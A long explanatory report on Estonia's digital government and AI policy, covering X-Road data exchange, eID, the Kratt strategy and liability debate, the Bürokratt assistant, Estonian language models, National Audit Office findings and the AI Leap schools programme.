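# Estonia's digital state, its Kratt AI strategy and the AI Leap schools programme

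## Data exchange, digital identity and the first AI plan, 2001–2021

Estonia, a Baltic country of just under 1.4 million people, has run most of its public services online since the early 2000s. These services rely on two systems. X-Road (X-tee in Estonian) lets public and private databases exchange data directly and securely, without a central database. The eID, a state-issued digital identity, lets people log in to services and sign documents. In 2019 the government adopted its first plan for building artificial intelligence on top of these systems. Officials call a practical AI application a kratt, after a servant creature in Estonian folklore, and from 2018 they also worked on a "Kratt law" to settle who is liable for harm that such an application causes.

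### One query through X-Road

In September 1996 Estonian television reported on an illegal "superdatabase" compiled by a hacker, Imre Perli. Anyone who had it could find a stranger's home address from a name, or look up the prime minister's debts. *Introduction of X-tee* (Veldre, 2016), a guide for the Information System Authority (RIA), which runs X-Road, gives the affair as a reason why Estonia has avoided central databases ever since. Instead, each agency would keep its own register, hold no copies of anyone else's, and request data when it needed it. This also avoids having two copies of an address that differ, with no way to know which is right. A pilot connected three databases in 2000, and X-Road has run since 2001.

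Veldre's example is a stray pet with a microchip. The municipality that caught it asks the Pet Register whose it is, and then asks the Population Register how to reach that person. Take the second query. Before sending it, the municipality needs a contract with RIA and a separate agreement with the keepers of the Population Register, who require proof that it needs the personal data for a public task. After that, one query goes like this:

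1. An official logs in to the municipality's own information system and enters the request. X-Road authenticates organisations only. Checking the official is the municipality's job, and its system adds the official's identity to the request.
2. The system passes the request to the municipality's security server, the gateway between an organisation and X-Road. This server checks the system's certificate, finds the address of the Population Register's security server and opens an encrypted channel to it, on which each server proves its identity with a certificate.
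3. The municipality's server signs the request with the municipality's key, writes request and signature to its log, and sends both.
4. The register's server checks that the municipality has permission for this particular service, verifies the signature, logs the message and hands the request to the register.
5. On the way back, the register's server attaches a hash of the request (a short fingerprint computed from its text), then signs and logs the answer. The municipality's server checks the signature and the hash, so that nobody can pair the answer with a different question. It logs the answer too, and delivers it.

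Those are the steps in X-Road's *Use Case Model for Member Communication* (2015), leaving out the error handling. Both sides end up with a signed copy of the question and the answer. A separate service then timestamps each server's new log entries, by default in batches once a minute, according to *How Is the Time-Stamping Service Used in X-Road?*, a page by NIIS, the Nordic institute that develops the software. If timestamping fails for four hours, the server stops processing messages. RIA's monthly security bulletin *June in cyberspace* recorded a disruption of the agency's own timestamping service.

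According to the architecture specification for X-Road (2015), the central server only distributes a list of members and of the certificate and timestamp issuers they may trust. Queries do not pass through it. Security servers keep a local copy of the list, so they can keep working during a short outage of the central server. Members can send only predefined types of request, so they cannot browse the data or, in Veldre's example, ask for all the black cats on White Street.

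According to X-Road's security specification, an organisation can switch off the logging of message contents, and the logs are stored unencrypted on the server by default. A signature proves who requested data, but it does not stop an official with a valid login from requesting it for a bad reason.

X-Road carries a large volume of queries for so small a country. Citing RIA's own factsheet, the National Capability Benchmark's *X-Road national data exchange layer* reports 374.9 million queries in July 2026 among 1,000 organisations, 251 of them government bodies. The software company Nortal calculated that between December 2025 and May 2026 two thirds of calls went from one government body to another, and that the state supplied the data in about 90% of all calls.

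### eID and e-Residency

Estonia's first eID was a chip card introduced in the early 2000s. The card's private keys never leave the chip. The holder unlocks them with a PIN, and the online service checks the result against a public key. Biometric Update's *Estonia has many digital service delivery lessons for Germany* lists the later options as Mobile-ID, which runs on a SIM card; Smart-ID, a private company's app; and, most recently, the state's own Eesti.ee app. According to the National Capability Benchmark, people logged in through the state authentication service 27.1 million times with Smart-ID in 2023 and 22.4 million times with the card or Mobile-ID. Access to state e-services therefore now depends heavily on a private product. According to RIA's *Smart-ID+ introduced on 26 February for more secure login to state e-services*, the newest version of Smart-ID, in use since 26 February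 2026, no longer requires users to type a personal code or compare verification codes at login, steps that fraudsters had learned to exploit.

The best-known weakness in the eID came to light in 2017, when researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their colleagues found that a widely used chip generated its keys from prime numbers with a recognisable structure. With enough computing power, an attacker could work out a card's private key from its public one, and then log in or sign as the holder without the physical card. Some 750,000 Estonian cards had the chip. The authorities knew of no actual theft, but in November 2017 they suspended the certificates on those cards until the holders had renewed them. Although X-Road has no single database to steal, the eID had a single point of failure in this chip, which came from a foreign supplier.

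e-Residency extends the digital identity to people who live abroad. It gives them access to Estonian services, mostly so that they can found and run a company, but no right to live in the country. Since December 2014 more than 135,000 people have signed up, according to ERR News' *Estonian e-residency program brought in €125 million in 2025*, though only about 63,000 cards are in circulation, which is the better guide to how many people can use the status today. New e-residents numbered 13,828 in 2025, and e-residents founded 5,556 companies that year. Liang (2026), in *Estonia’s e‑Residency programme sees record growth in business creation*, reported more than 4,200 further companies by mid-September 2026. The €125 million is the programme's estimate of the taxes and fees it brought in, against costs of €10 million.

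### What this base gives AI, and what it does not

Every resident has one personal code across all registers, so anyone building an AI application on these systems starts with records that share a key. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) describes a support system that uses linked records without machine learning. Twice a year, it combines data from nine registers and gives municipal case workers a list of local people aged 16 to 26 who are neither working nor studying. By 2019, RIA was also running an AI application on X-Road traffic to detect security incidents.

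Since 2017, residents have also been able to use the logs to see which institutions opened their data and why, although only four large agencies had joined this data tracker by September 2019. AlgorithmWatch found the tracker a poor guide to profiling because residents could not always tell whether an official had read their record or a program had processed it.

X-Road ensures that data arrives unaltered, but it does not correct errors such as a wrong address. In May 2019 Estonia's AI Taskforce (2019), the government's expert group, reported that data quality had been a problem in AI projects to date, especially when one agency needed data from another. Health projects stalled because patient records contained free text. There was no central overview of the state's data, so a team could not be sure that the records it wanted existed. Cleaning data could take up a large part of a project's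 budget.

Agencies also need legal permission to use the data that their systems can exchange. Data protection law limits them to collecting personal data for a stated purpose, and the taskforce stressed that this limit still applies when they train or run an AI system. Automated decisions need a separate legal basis. The Unemployment Insurance Act provides one for the Unemployment Insurance Fund, and a member of the fund's council said that it makes 50% of its benefit decisions without any human involvement. This seems to contradict the taskforce's finding that no AI application in the public sector made decisions independently. The most likely explanation is that the fund's system applies fixed rules, and the taskforce did not count such software as AI.

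### The expert group and its kratts

On 27 March 2018 the Government Office and the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications announced an expert group of officials, academics and people from companies to write a national AI strategy and a bill (Government Office of Estonia, *Estonia will have an artificial intelligence strategy*, 2018). The announcement equated kratts with "fully autonomous information systems". In Estonian folklore, a kratt is a servant that its master builds from hay or old household items, and it turns harmful when left unsupervised.

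When the group, led by Siim Sikkut, the ministry's deputy secretary general for IT, reported in May 2019, it had narrowed the meaning of "kratt" to a practical application of narrow AI "performing a specific function". Narrow AI handles one kind of task. The group excluded systems that could do anything a human can, because none existed. One institution had delayed a project because its staff could not agree on what a kratt was and what machine learning was.

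The group counted 16 public-sector kratts in use or in testing, up from a few the year before. Their tasks were modest: one checked whether farmers had mown their meadows, as part of subsidy controls, and others predicted where the police should send highway patrols, matched jobseekers with vacancies or counted cars on Tallinn's cameras. The group argued that the state should try AI in as many places as possible, rather than choose a few priority fields, because nobody yet knew where it would be useful. It also wanted the state to remove common obstacles. Managers did not know what to ask for, and IT departments did not know the business well enough to suggest it. Agencies also feared having to repay European grants if an experiment failed, so the group wanted more funding that tolerated failure. It proposed chief data officers in the ministries, reusable software components, and a shared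 virtual assistant for the whole state called Bürokratt.

### The strategy of July 2019

The cabinet adopted *Estonia's national artificial intelligence strategy 2019-2021* (Government of the Republic of Estonia, 2019) on 25 July 2019. The strategy is essentially a table of actions, with a responsible agency and a deadline for each. The largest of its four strands has 30 items on AI in the public sector. The others have 12 on companies, nine on research and education, and one on law.

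The government put the cost at no less than €10 million over three years, from existing funding. Three research groups were to share €1.5 million a year, and a competence centre for machine learning was to get up to €3 million in all, together as much as €7.5 million. The strategy estimated at least €500,000 for AI projects inside government agencies for 2019 and 2020, whereas the taskforce had estimated that reaching 50 kratts would initially cost €7–8 million. Agencies could apply to general IT funds for the difference, but the strategy did not guarantee the money.

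The target of 50 applications came from the country's wider digital agenda, and the deadline was usually given as the end of 2020. When the council that oversees the digital state approved the plan in June 2019, the government repeated that the number would rise from 16 to 50 the next year, according to Estonian World's *Estonia approves the action plan for implementing AI*. AlgorithmWatch reported at least 23 in October 2019, and Fourtané (2020), in *KrattAI*, reported around 30 at the start of June 2020. The number had grown by roughly one a month, and reaching the target would have taken about 20 more in seven months. The counts are not fully comparable, because the 16 included applications still in testing, while the 30 were "identified as active". The National Audit Office later examined how many applications agencies were actually using.

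Some of the softer measures, such as training, moved faster. An Estonian version of the Finnish online course *Elements of AI* opened in November 2019, five months before its deadline. Nobody evaluated the strategy as a whole, according to its entry in the OECD's *National AI Strategy 1.0* (2025).

### The Kratt law

In 2018 the expert group had to write a bill that would allow fully autonomous systems "in all areas of life" and make clear who supervised them. Marten Kaevats, an adviser at the Government Office, explained that existing law might not be enough because even the maker of an AI system cannot always tell why it reached a decision. Without the usual chain of cause and effect, he said, it is not obvious who is to blame.

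Suppose a grocer's delivery robot clips a pedestrian on a pavement in Tallinn and breaks her wrist. Who pays for the injury if nobody was steering the robot, its software keeps learning from experience, and neither the grocer nor the manufacturer that sold the robot was plainly careless?

The most radical answer was to make the robot a legal person, as the law does with companies. There would then always be a defendant, even where no human took the decision, and the robot could carry its own insurance. But the pedestrian would win a judgment against a machine that owns nothing. If the law required someone to fund or insure the robot, that would presumably be the grocer, who could pay the pedestrian directly. The taskforce's lawyers rejected the idea for much the same reason, saying it would create an illusion of legal certainty and leave liability unsolved. They added that kratts carry out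 tasks that humans set, and that no known system had intentions of its own. They also rejected a central register of autonomous systems. Even so, AlgorithmWatch wrote in 2020 that the economic ministry was considering a legal status for AI.

Another option, borrowed from the law of agency (acting on someone else's behalf), is to treat whatever the robot does as an act of its user, so the pedestrian knows whom to sue. The taskforce favoured this rule for private users and, more firmly, for the state. A public authority using the robot could not have excused itself by blaming the manufacturer's mistake or bad data. But in ordinary tort law, a defendant who proves that it took due care is usually not liable. A grocer with good maintenance records might prove this, and the pedestrian would then have to pay her own medical bills even though the robot's act counted as the grocer's.

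Strict liability closes the gap because it does not depend on fault. The grocer would escape liability only in cases of force majeure, but could try to recover the money from the manufacturer and insure against the rest. Estonia's Law of Obligations Act already has such a rule for sources of increased danger. The argument for extending it is that whoever profits from a self-learning system should bear its risks, especially when nobody can predict what it will do. The taskforce countered that software is not dangerous in itself. It makes little sense to apply the same rule to a chatbot as to a machine on a pavement. The group wanted lawmakers to consider strict liability for sensitive uses such as medicine and service robots, where people could be hurt or killed, and to leave other uses to judges, case by case. The pedestrian's case looks like one the group had in mind. Parliament had amended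 the Traffic Act in June 2017 to define delivery robots and let them use pavements, but no express rule made their users strictly liable, so she would have to persuade a court.

She could also claim against the manufacturer, which is best placed to make the robot safer and is liable for defects even when it is not at fault. But she must prove the damage and what caused it, which the taskforce feared could be technically impossible for a consumer. The manufacturer is also not liable if the science of the day could not have revealed the defect when the product went on sale, which is a generous defence for software that keeps learning after the sale.

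The taskforce recommended small amendments and saw no need for a single "kratt act" or for any change to the foundations of the legal system. It said parliament should remove unnecessary requirements for human involvement, such as some signatures, specify in law to whom a kratt's acts are attributed, and extend criminal law to people who commit offences through a kratt. This was the simplest approach and the least likely to lock a young technology into rigid rules, but it gave up much of the clarity the government had asked for in 2018. Under this approach, the pedestrian can certainly sue the grocer and has a decent argument for strict liability, but has a weak claim against the manufacturer, and the outcome depends on the judge.

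Redefining the kratt had already removed much of the case for a grand law, since the fully autonomous systems the bill was meant to govern turned out not to exist in Estonian government. The only legal item in the July 2019 strategy was a package of changes to various acts, still called the "kratt-law", which the Ministry of Justice was to send to the Riigikogu, the Estonian parliament, by June 2020.

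No single act ever passed, probably mainly because of lawmaking in the EU. The rules on manufacturers' liability came from a 1985 European directive that Estonia could not rewrite alone, and the European Commission had convened experts on revising it in 2018. In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, a regulation that binds every member state directly. An Estonian statute covering the same ground would have risked being out of date within a few years. But the AI Act sets duties for those who build and use AI systems, and does not decide who compensates people injured by them. In 2021 Estonian courts still decided that under the Law of Obligations Act.

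## Bürokratt, Estonian-language AI and the audits, 2020–2026

### The plans after 2021

The 2019 strategy was followed by a plan for 2022–2023, with a budget of €20 million, and then by *Tehisintellekti tegevuskava 2024–2026*. The ministries of economic affairs, justice and education set aside at least €85 million in this latest plan, although the National Audit Office of Estonia's *Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations* (2025) puts its budget at €60 million. The auditors counted only €12 million of that as money for building AI applications. The rest pays for research, training, language technology, computing power and legal work.

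In 2019 the government mainly wanted to build basic capacity, but by 2024 it wanted a more efficient state and easier-to-use e-services. The third plan is part of the Data and AI White Paper (*Andmete ja tehisintellekti valge raamat 2024-2030*), which sets goals for data, for AI in the state and the economy, and for keeping both trustworthy. It includes a binding list of ten office tasks to automate, such as meeting memos and small procurement documents, according to Russo, Mollins and Rispal's AI chapter in the OECD's 2026 economic survey of Estonia.

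Some goals, such as training for public employees, reappeared from one plan to the next. The 2022–2023 plan set a deadline of September 2023 for a roadmap towards shared AI infrastructure in the government cloud. The next plan extended the deadline by a year, but in December 2024 the roadmap was still at the analysis stage. In the third plan, the ministries promised to report progress to the public at least once a year. When the auditors finished their work that December, the economic ministry had not written an implementation report on any of the AI strategies.

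The third plan's main targets are due on 31 December 2026. By then the public sector should have 300 AI applications, up from 130 at the end of 2023, and 100 agencies should be using Bürokratt, up from eight.

### One question to Bürokratt

Officials published their vision for Bürokratt, the state's virtual assistant, on 24 February 2020, according to *Burokratt* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. They wanted people to be able to reach all of the state's roughly 3,000 e-services from one device, by voice, text or sign language, according to Interoperable Europe's *Government Virtual Assistant Bürokratt*. In practice, Bürokratt is a chat window on the websites of individual agencies. Each agency runs its own copy of the software, usually in the government cloud, and supplies its own texts.

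Someone who has locked their ID card by typing the wrong PIN three times can ask for help in the chat window on id.ee, RIA's support site for the eID.

In the earlier version of Bürokratt, staff had to give the assistant a fixed set of questions and answers. The software matched a user's message to the closest question in the set and showed the prepared answer. It could not help with a problem staff had not anticipated, such as locked PINs, and someone had to edit the answers by hand whenever a rule changed. On the other hand, it gave users only answers that officials had written.

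The newer version uses a large language model. Id.ee was the first site to run it, according to Apolitical, a platform for public servants. RIA explained how it works in *Algoritmi kasutuse ülevaade* (2024), a transparency form for the government's planned register of algorithms. The software first searches texts chosen by the agency, such as guides, service descriptions and FAQs. For general questions, it can also search the state's online collection of laws and the articles on eesti.ee. This step, called retrieval, doesn't need a list of expected questions because it looks for passages relevant to what the user asked. The language model then uses the question and the passages to write an answer in Estonian, with a link to the source.

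If the assistant cannot answer, or the user would rather talk to a person, an official takes over the chat. The official can ask the user to log in through the state authentication service and can then look up the user's data in state registers. The language model is no longer connected to the chat at this point, so it does not receive the data. Agency staff later read conversations and correct the texts on which any wrong answers were based.

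If she had asked id.ee about a tax refund, the right text would have been at the Tax and Customs Board. RIA plans to handle such questions with a central classifier, a program that works out which agency a question belongs to and passes it to that agency's Bürokratt. This part of the original vision would spare people from having to know how the state is organised, but it has been slow to arrive. The third action plan set a deadline of the end of 2024 for routing between agencies, and in RIA's form it was still a future step. In September 2025 Liutkevičius, who heads RIA's AI and innovation unit, reported in *Läbipaistvad ja privaatsed TI-assistendid riigisüsteemides* good progress on the network and a working anonymiser, a tool that removes personal details from text. The OECD's database entry, updated in November 2026, describes automatic routing as though people could already use it, but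 gives no launch date.

Descriptions of the assistant's other abilities also go further than RIA's own account. Russo and colleagues write that Bürokratt can help fill in forms, fetch personal data with consent and start a benefit application. In RIA's form, filing applications and checking their status through the chatbot are listed as aims, and officials handle personal data after the handover. The agency's page *Artificial Intelligence*, last updated in June 2026, describes Bürokratt more modestly as helping people find information about public services and passing them to customer service if it cannot help.

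Liutkevičius's slides present restricting Bürokratt to agencies' own data as a way to avoid hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes invent. Retrieval makes these less likely, but a model can still misread the right page or repeat information that is out of date. In the transparency form, RIA rated the chance of wrong information as medium and the direct harm to people's rights as low, since Bürokratt makes no decisions and people can turn to an official.

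### Agencies, costs and results

Ott Velsberg, the government's chief data officer, told Computer Weekly in an early interview that the platform cost a little under €500,000, less than one year of licences for commercial chatbots. Twenty agencies were interested. By the time of the audit overview, the state had spent more than €6 million on development and ten organisations used the platform, an average of about €600,000 each. That average falls with each new organisation, because the software is free and hosting costs an agency only about €150 a month plus charges for the language model. The European Commission lists €53 million in EU support for two projects combined, Bürokratt and the move of the state's basic IT services to shared infrastructure.

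The number of users has grown slowly:

| Date | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 (planned) | 10 departments | Biometric Update |
| End of 2023 | 8 agencies | Third action plan |
| December 2024 | 10 organisations | National Audit Office of Estonia |
| Winter 2024–25 | 11 agencies | *Algoritmi kasutuse ülevaade* |
| October 2025 | 18 organisations | Velsberg, via Apolitical |
| March 2026 | 22 "service environments" | *Burokratt* |
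| End of 2026 (target) | 100 agencies | Third action plan |

Velsberg gave the figure of 18, still in circulation in 2026, to the trade publication GovInsider for Thian's article *Estonia eyes cross-border interoperability for Bürokratt, its ‘Siri of public services’*. Most of the 18 were probably still using fixed questions and answers rather than the new version, since a month earlier, in September 2025, only one agency had the language model running on its public site and more than ten were testing it. The March 2026 figure may count websites rather than organisations, and one agency can have several. Even if it does count organisations, Bürokratt gained 14 users in 27 months and would have needed another 78 in the following nine to reach the target.

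Part of the delay had outside causes. The third action plan notes that agencies' expectations rose sharply once generative AI became widespread, and RIA had to rebuild an assistant it had only just put into service. Agencies also have to collect and tidy their texts before they can join.

No published figures show whether people get better service. According to the OECD's database entry, the programme tracks how often people contact institutions and how many questions receive correct answers, and it reports positive effects in most places. RIA wrote in its transparency form that totals are lacking partly because each agency keeps its own data and legal obstacles make it hard to add up the time saved across agencies.

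### Models for a small language

About a million people speak Estonian. Nouns have 14 cases, and the stem often changes too. For example, *kratt* becomes *krati* in the genitive and *kratti* in the partitive. Speech recognition, translation and search systems have to treat these as forms of one word, but there is far less text and recorded speech to train them on than in English. Foreign companies also have little commercial reason to fix their products' errors in Estonian for such a small market. This is a practical problem for the state because Bürokratt is of little use to people if it can't correctly process their everyday Estonian.

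The Ministry of Education and Research has supported Estonian language technology since 2006. The University of Tartu, home of the research group TartuNLP, built translation and speech synthesis components that any agency or company can reuse for free. Tallinn University of Technology built a transcription tool and the public speech recognition service Tekstiks. In 2022 a public campaign asked people with different accents and dialects to donate recordings of their speech as training material. The results are in daily use. The Riigikogu transcribes its sittings with a system called HANS, and the public broadcaster produces live subtitles. But the ministries conceded in the third action plan that such components become outdated quickly, and that only a few of the more than 60 are easy to reuse.

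Large language models are harder for a small country to build, because training one from scratch takes huge amounts of text and computing power. Estonia has no supercomputer for this, and its researchers use LUMI in Finland. Russo and colleagues found no large language model credited to Estonian developers. They counted 99 models tailored to Estonian on the sharing site Hugging Face, all retrained from models for other languages.

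*EstLLM* (2026) takes the same approach. Its developers started from two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and the Swiss model Apertus. They trained both on more text to improve their Estonian, then trained them to follow instructions, and released the results for others to use. Because extra training in one language can damage a model's existing abilities, the developers also tested blends of the original Llama and their own version. A setting *t* controls the blend, from 0 for the original weights to 1 for the Estonian ones. To compare finished models, they showed people two models' answers side by side and asked which was better in each of several categories. They also ran a public ranking in Estonian, based on votes on such pairs.

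Until recently there was no comprehensive test of language models in Estonian. In *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025), Lillepalu and Alumäe compared 32 models on seven sets of tasks, including grammar, vocabulary, summaries and general knowledge. They took all the material from Estonian sources because machine-translated tests can contain unnatural language and questions about other places. Human ratings agreed moderately to strongly with the test scores, depending on the task.

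They also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial American model from early 2025, grade the answers, and its grades agreed closely with those of human judges. Russo and colleagues leave open whether Estonia needs its own model if a general-purpose one can judge Estonian that well, and they point out that many Estonians speak English. They nonetheless recommend that Estonia build up its ability to adapt and run models for Estonian and for public services. The case for that depends more on control over the model than on grammar. RIA's transparency form refers readers to OpenAI's page on GPT-4 for information on how the language model behind Bürokratt was trained, so the state's assistant seems to have depended on a foreign supplier's model. An open model that Estonia can run itself would reduce that dependence, even if it wrote slightly worse Estonian.

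### What the auditors counted

The government's website kratid.ee lists more than 130 AI applications, so on paper Estonia passed its first target of 50 long ago. To find out how many were in use, the National Audit Office sent a questionnaire to 58 ministries, agencies and other public bodies, and 48 replied. Between July and December 2024 its auditors also interviewed officials and read the strategies. They published the overview on 30 May 2025.

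Twenty of the 48 organisations had created AI applications, and together they had fewer than 30 in active use. According to the overview's summary, however, about 30 exist and most are still being tested, which would leave far fewer in regular use. The list of 130 is not directly comparable with these figures because it includes applications from bodies that did not take part in the survey. The auditors also found that nobody had updated the list for two to three years, that it included applications no longer in use, and that specialists doubted whether many of the entries were AI at all, since the applications could not learn from data.

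This also undermines the current target. The ministries used the same 130 as the starting point for their goal of 300 applications by the end of 2026, but elsewhere in the action plan it is the number of projects that agencies had carried out, so a project that ended after a trial counts as much as a system in daily use.

The working applications have narrow tasks. OTT, at the Unemployment Insurance Fund, supports counsellors by summarising a jobseeker's situation, estimating the chance that the person will find work within six months and the risk of losing it again later, and listing the factors that matter most. The Tax and Customs Board has models that look for fraudulent VAT refunds and undeclared labour taxes, and software that searches X-ray images for contraband. At the Environment Agency, AI sorts trail-camera pictures by species, and a conventional statistical model then estimates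 the number of animals in the area. The farm subsidy agency still uses satellite images to check whether farmers have mown their fields.

Ten of the 48 organisations had Bürokratt, the most common Estonian-made application. ChatGPT was the most widespread AI tool overall, and 35 organisations had used it. Employees could open it in a browser, and it was not part of any of the government's plans. Seventeen organisations had used Microsoft's Copilot. Although 41 organisations used ready-made foreign tools, 33 had no internal rules on how to do so safely.

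Of the 20 organisations with their own applications, 19 said a main benefit was less work for staff, and nine mentioned lower costs. These are the opinions of the people who built the systems. The auditors judged that most applications had not yet brought significant savings, better services or faster decisions.

Poor data was the most common obstacle, cited by 16 of the 20. Across the whole survey, 38 organisations rated their data as poor or merely satisfactory, and "satisfactory" on the questionnaire meant that the data held back many projects. A third did nothing to assess or improve their data. Health records still contained the free text that the expert group had complained about in 2019. Twelve of the 20 lacked technical knowledge, and ten cited legal restrictions. The auditors thought agencies often abandoned projects because they did not know what the data protection rules allowed.

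Money came second, with 13 mentions, and it helps explain why the list has so many discontinued projects. EU grants pay for most new applications but usually not for maintenance, which the agency must fund from its own budget once the grant ends. Of the 48 agencies, 37 had no plan or targets for AI.

In their action plan, the ministries also listed weaknesses in the public sector, among them that agencies build what is easy to build but has little effect, that they duplicate one another's work, and that employees do AI projects at night on top of their normal duties. In December 2024 the government began to replace the outdated list. It asked agencies to describe each algorithm that could affect people's rights, including its purpose, data, risks and human oversight, and planned to publish the answers as a register. RIA replied with a form on Bürokratt. The auditors wanted the Ministry of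 Justice and Digital Affairs, which took over AI policy in January 2025, to do more to address the obstacles by providing guidance, training and legal advice.

### Comparisons with other countries

The Estonian overview was part of a 12-country project. Between May 2024 and December 2025, the countries' audit offices worked through more than 92 shared questions on nine topics, from budgets to language technology. In a statement on the results, *Parallel audit of 12 countries on the implementation of artificial intelligence solutions* (2026), the Estonian office said Estonia was at a fairly similar level to the others. It added that AI had not yet brought significant benefits in service quality, decision speed or costs.

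This is a sobering result for a country with Estonia's digital reputation, but the comparison is rough because the Estonian data dates from 2024, not every office could answer every question, and no Nordic country took part. EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), the joint report by the European audit offices, shows that Estonia's problems are common. Every participating country was short of AI experts, and fewer than half had a clearly defined AI budget. Many governments reported higher productivity, but few measured it consistently. Most were developing language technology for their own languages, usually with outside suppliers.

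Russo and colleagues are more positive about the Estonian state, which they call a vital early adopter and testbed. They base this partly on the figures of more than 130 projects and around 60 authorities, unchanged since the end of 2023. Their new evidence is mostly about companies. The share of firms with at least ten employees that use AI rose from about 14% in 2024 to 23.4% in 2025, above the EU average of 20%. Among large firms it was 53%, compared with 75–80% in the leading Nordic countries.

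In the third action plan, the ministries aimed for 26% of companies to use AI by 2026, up from 5.2%. This target is within reach, unlike the one for Bürokratt, probably because companies could buy ready-made tools, whereas RIA had to build a service and persuade each agency to prepare its data. Ready-made tools have also shaped how firms use AI, which is mostly for marketing and administration, and less than the EU average in production and research. Labour productivity in Estonia fell from about 89% of the EU average in 2021 to 79% in 2025. Russo and colleagues expect larger gains only if AI spreads beyond office work, and they recommend more training for workers because current programmes focus on young people.

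## AI in upper secondary schools: the AI Leap programme, 2025–2026

AI Leap (TI-Hüpe in Estonian), the best known of the programmes for young people, is a public-private partnership that gives upper secondary schools AI tools and training. President Alar Karis launched it on 25 February 2025. According to the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* (2025), 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 and 3,000 teachers would get free access to leading AI applications from 1 September 2025. The programme would expand to vocational schools and new tenth-graders in September 2026, adding 38,000 students and 2,000 teachers.

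### A second Tiger Leap

The name refers to Tiger Leap, which started in 1996 and put computers and internet connections into every Estonian school. Karis credits Tiger Leap with starting the digital state. AI Leap's organisers also copied its structure by setting up a foundation, this time with the state and private companies as co-founders. Linnar Viik, one of Tiger Leap's architects, co-founded AI Leap. Bardone and Forsler (2026), in *Education Futures in the Making*, quote a participant who described the reasoning as "look how well that worked out - now it will also work out!"

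In 1996 neither schools nor students had the technology, so everyone learned together, but with AI the students were ahead. Ivo Visak, who runs the AI Leap Foundation, told the e-Governance Academy's podcast that the education system is the one leaping. *Student engagement with AI tools in learning*, by Granström and Oppi, surveyed 15,631 students in grades 6 to 12 in 2024 and found that about 90% of those in upper secondary school had used AI for learning. Ten months later, 47% of teachers had still never used it in their work, according to *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in Estonia's newspaper for teachers, Õpetajate Leht.

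*Estonia Expands AI in Schools With ChatGPT Edu Rollout* put the planned budget at €3.2 million for the first year and €6 million for 2026. The final budget for the pilot year was €4 million, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*. The ministry pays half, and private partners such as the telecoms company Telia pay the rest. The total comes to about €160 for each student and teacher in the pilot, including training and research.

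### Teachers in August, students in January

Teachers started on time and had free premium accounts for ChatGPT and Google's Gemini from August 2025. The pilot covered all 154 upper secondary schools and about 4,900 teachers, many more than planned. Each school has a learning group, led by two teachers whom AI Leap has trained, in which teachers try out the tools and compare what works in their subjects. In GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, Visak said that teachers soon forget what they hear in top-down courses, whereas colleagues can change how a school works. Nine regional managers coordinate seminars across seven regions, according to Euronews (2026).

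Students did not get access on 1 September. Schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in formal teaching, and the rules on minors' data were a further obstacle. Parliament amended the law in December 2025. The researchers also wanted a tutor that asks questions, and rejected the standard version of ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's product for educational institutions. Jaan Aru, a University of Tartu researcher who works on the programme, explained the decision on the Education Futures podcast. About 900 students tested the resulting application, Iti, between October and December, and it opened to all students in the pilot in late January 2026.

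The original announcement named OpenAI and Anthropic as companies in talks with the government, and an Anthropic executive said the company was proud to support Estonia's vision. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* reported that by October 2025 the programme had deals with OpenAI and Google. The talks with Anthropic seem to have ended without a deal for schools, apparently with no public explanation. GovInsider at first credited Anthropic with helping to develop the student application, but issued a correction on 9 April 2026 that the company was not involved.

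In autumn 2026 the programme expanded to vocational schools. They had waited a year, partly because the organisers did not know how well it would work and partly because the schools were introducing four-year courses with more general subjects. Visak said in Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) that every vocational school he knew of had asked to join. The schools' managers began training in September, and monthly seminars for the leaders of learning groups were to start in November.

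Basic schools, which teach grades 1 to 9, joined too, but only for teacher training. Their pupils do not get Iti, and some people consider this too cautious. In Politico's *Kristina Kallas* (2026), the education minister argued that children first need basic knowledge, literacy, numeracy and social skills. Visak acknowledges that basic-school pupils already use AI on a massive scale. So for now, the youngest users are left with the commercial chatbots that worried the programme's designers.

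### One request to Iti

If a student asks for an essay about the Greek gods, ordinary ChatGPT writes one, but Iti first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. This makes the student think about the task before getting help. Iti is then supposed to help with a plan, prompt the student to find their own mistakes and ask them to explain their reasoning.

Both products come from the same company. They differ mainly in their system instructions, the text given to the model along with the conversation to tell it how to behave. Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for a good tutor, such as reassuring students that confusion is part of learning. The team keeps testing Iti against these criteria and adjusts it where it falls short. Iti's answers are brief, and they are only in Estonian except in language lessons.

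An Irish parliamentary committee heard that the app, Iti, gives no direct answers, according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*. Apolitical describes a less strict approach, in which the app asks questions first and then helps. Neither account makes clear how much of an essay Iti will write for a student who keeps insisting.

OpenAI may not use students' conversations to train its models, and the data must stay in Europe. Visak told GovInsider that a recent law treats the chats as private correspondence, so teachers cannot read them without the student's explicit consent. This privacy matters because students use AI tools partly as diaries and mix schoolwork with personal problems. When Iti detects warning signs in a chat, it refers the student to Estonian support services, whereas an American chatbot might suggest calling 911 instead of 112,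 the Estonian emergency number.

Even when a student writes something alarming, teachers cannot look at the chat without consent, so a lot depends on whether the student follows the advice. Researchers can study anonymised conversations, and Visak acknowledged a wider debate about whether this is ethical.

### How many people use it

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) wrote that ChatGPT Edu "now reaches over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers" in Estonia. Nine days earlier, Politico reported that around half of the 20,000 students were using the new platform. OpenAI's figure matches the total entitled to an account, so it almost certainly measures access rather than use.

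The most detailed figures are from March. By then 7,700 of the 20,000 students (about 38%) had activated an account, and just under half of those, or about 19% of all students, used it each week. Politico's figure of "half" is plausible if students kept signing up during the spring, but it probably refers to accounts rather than regular use. The programme does not try to increase use for its own sake, and teachers and students decide how to use Iti.

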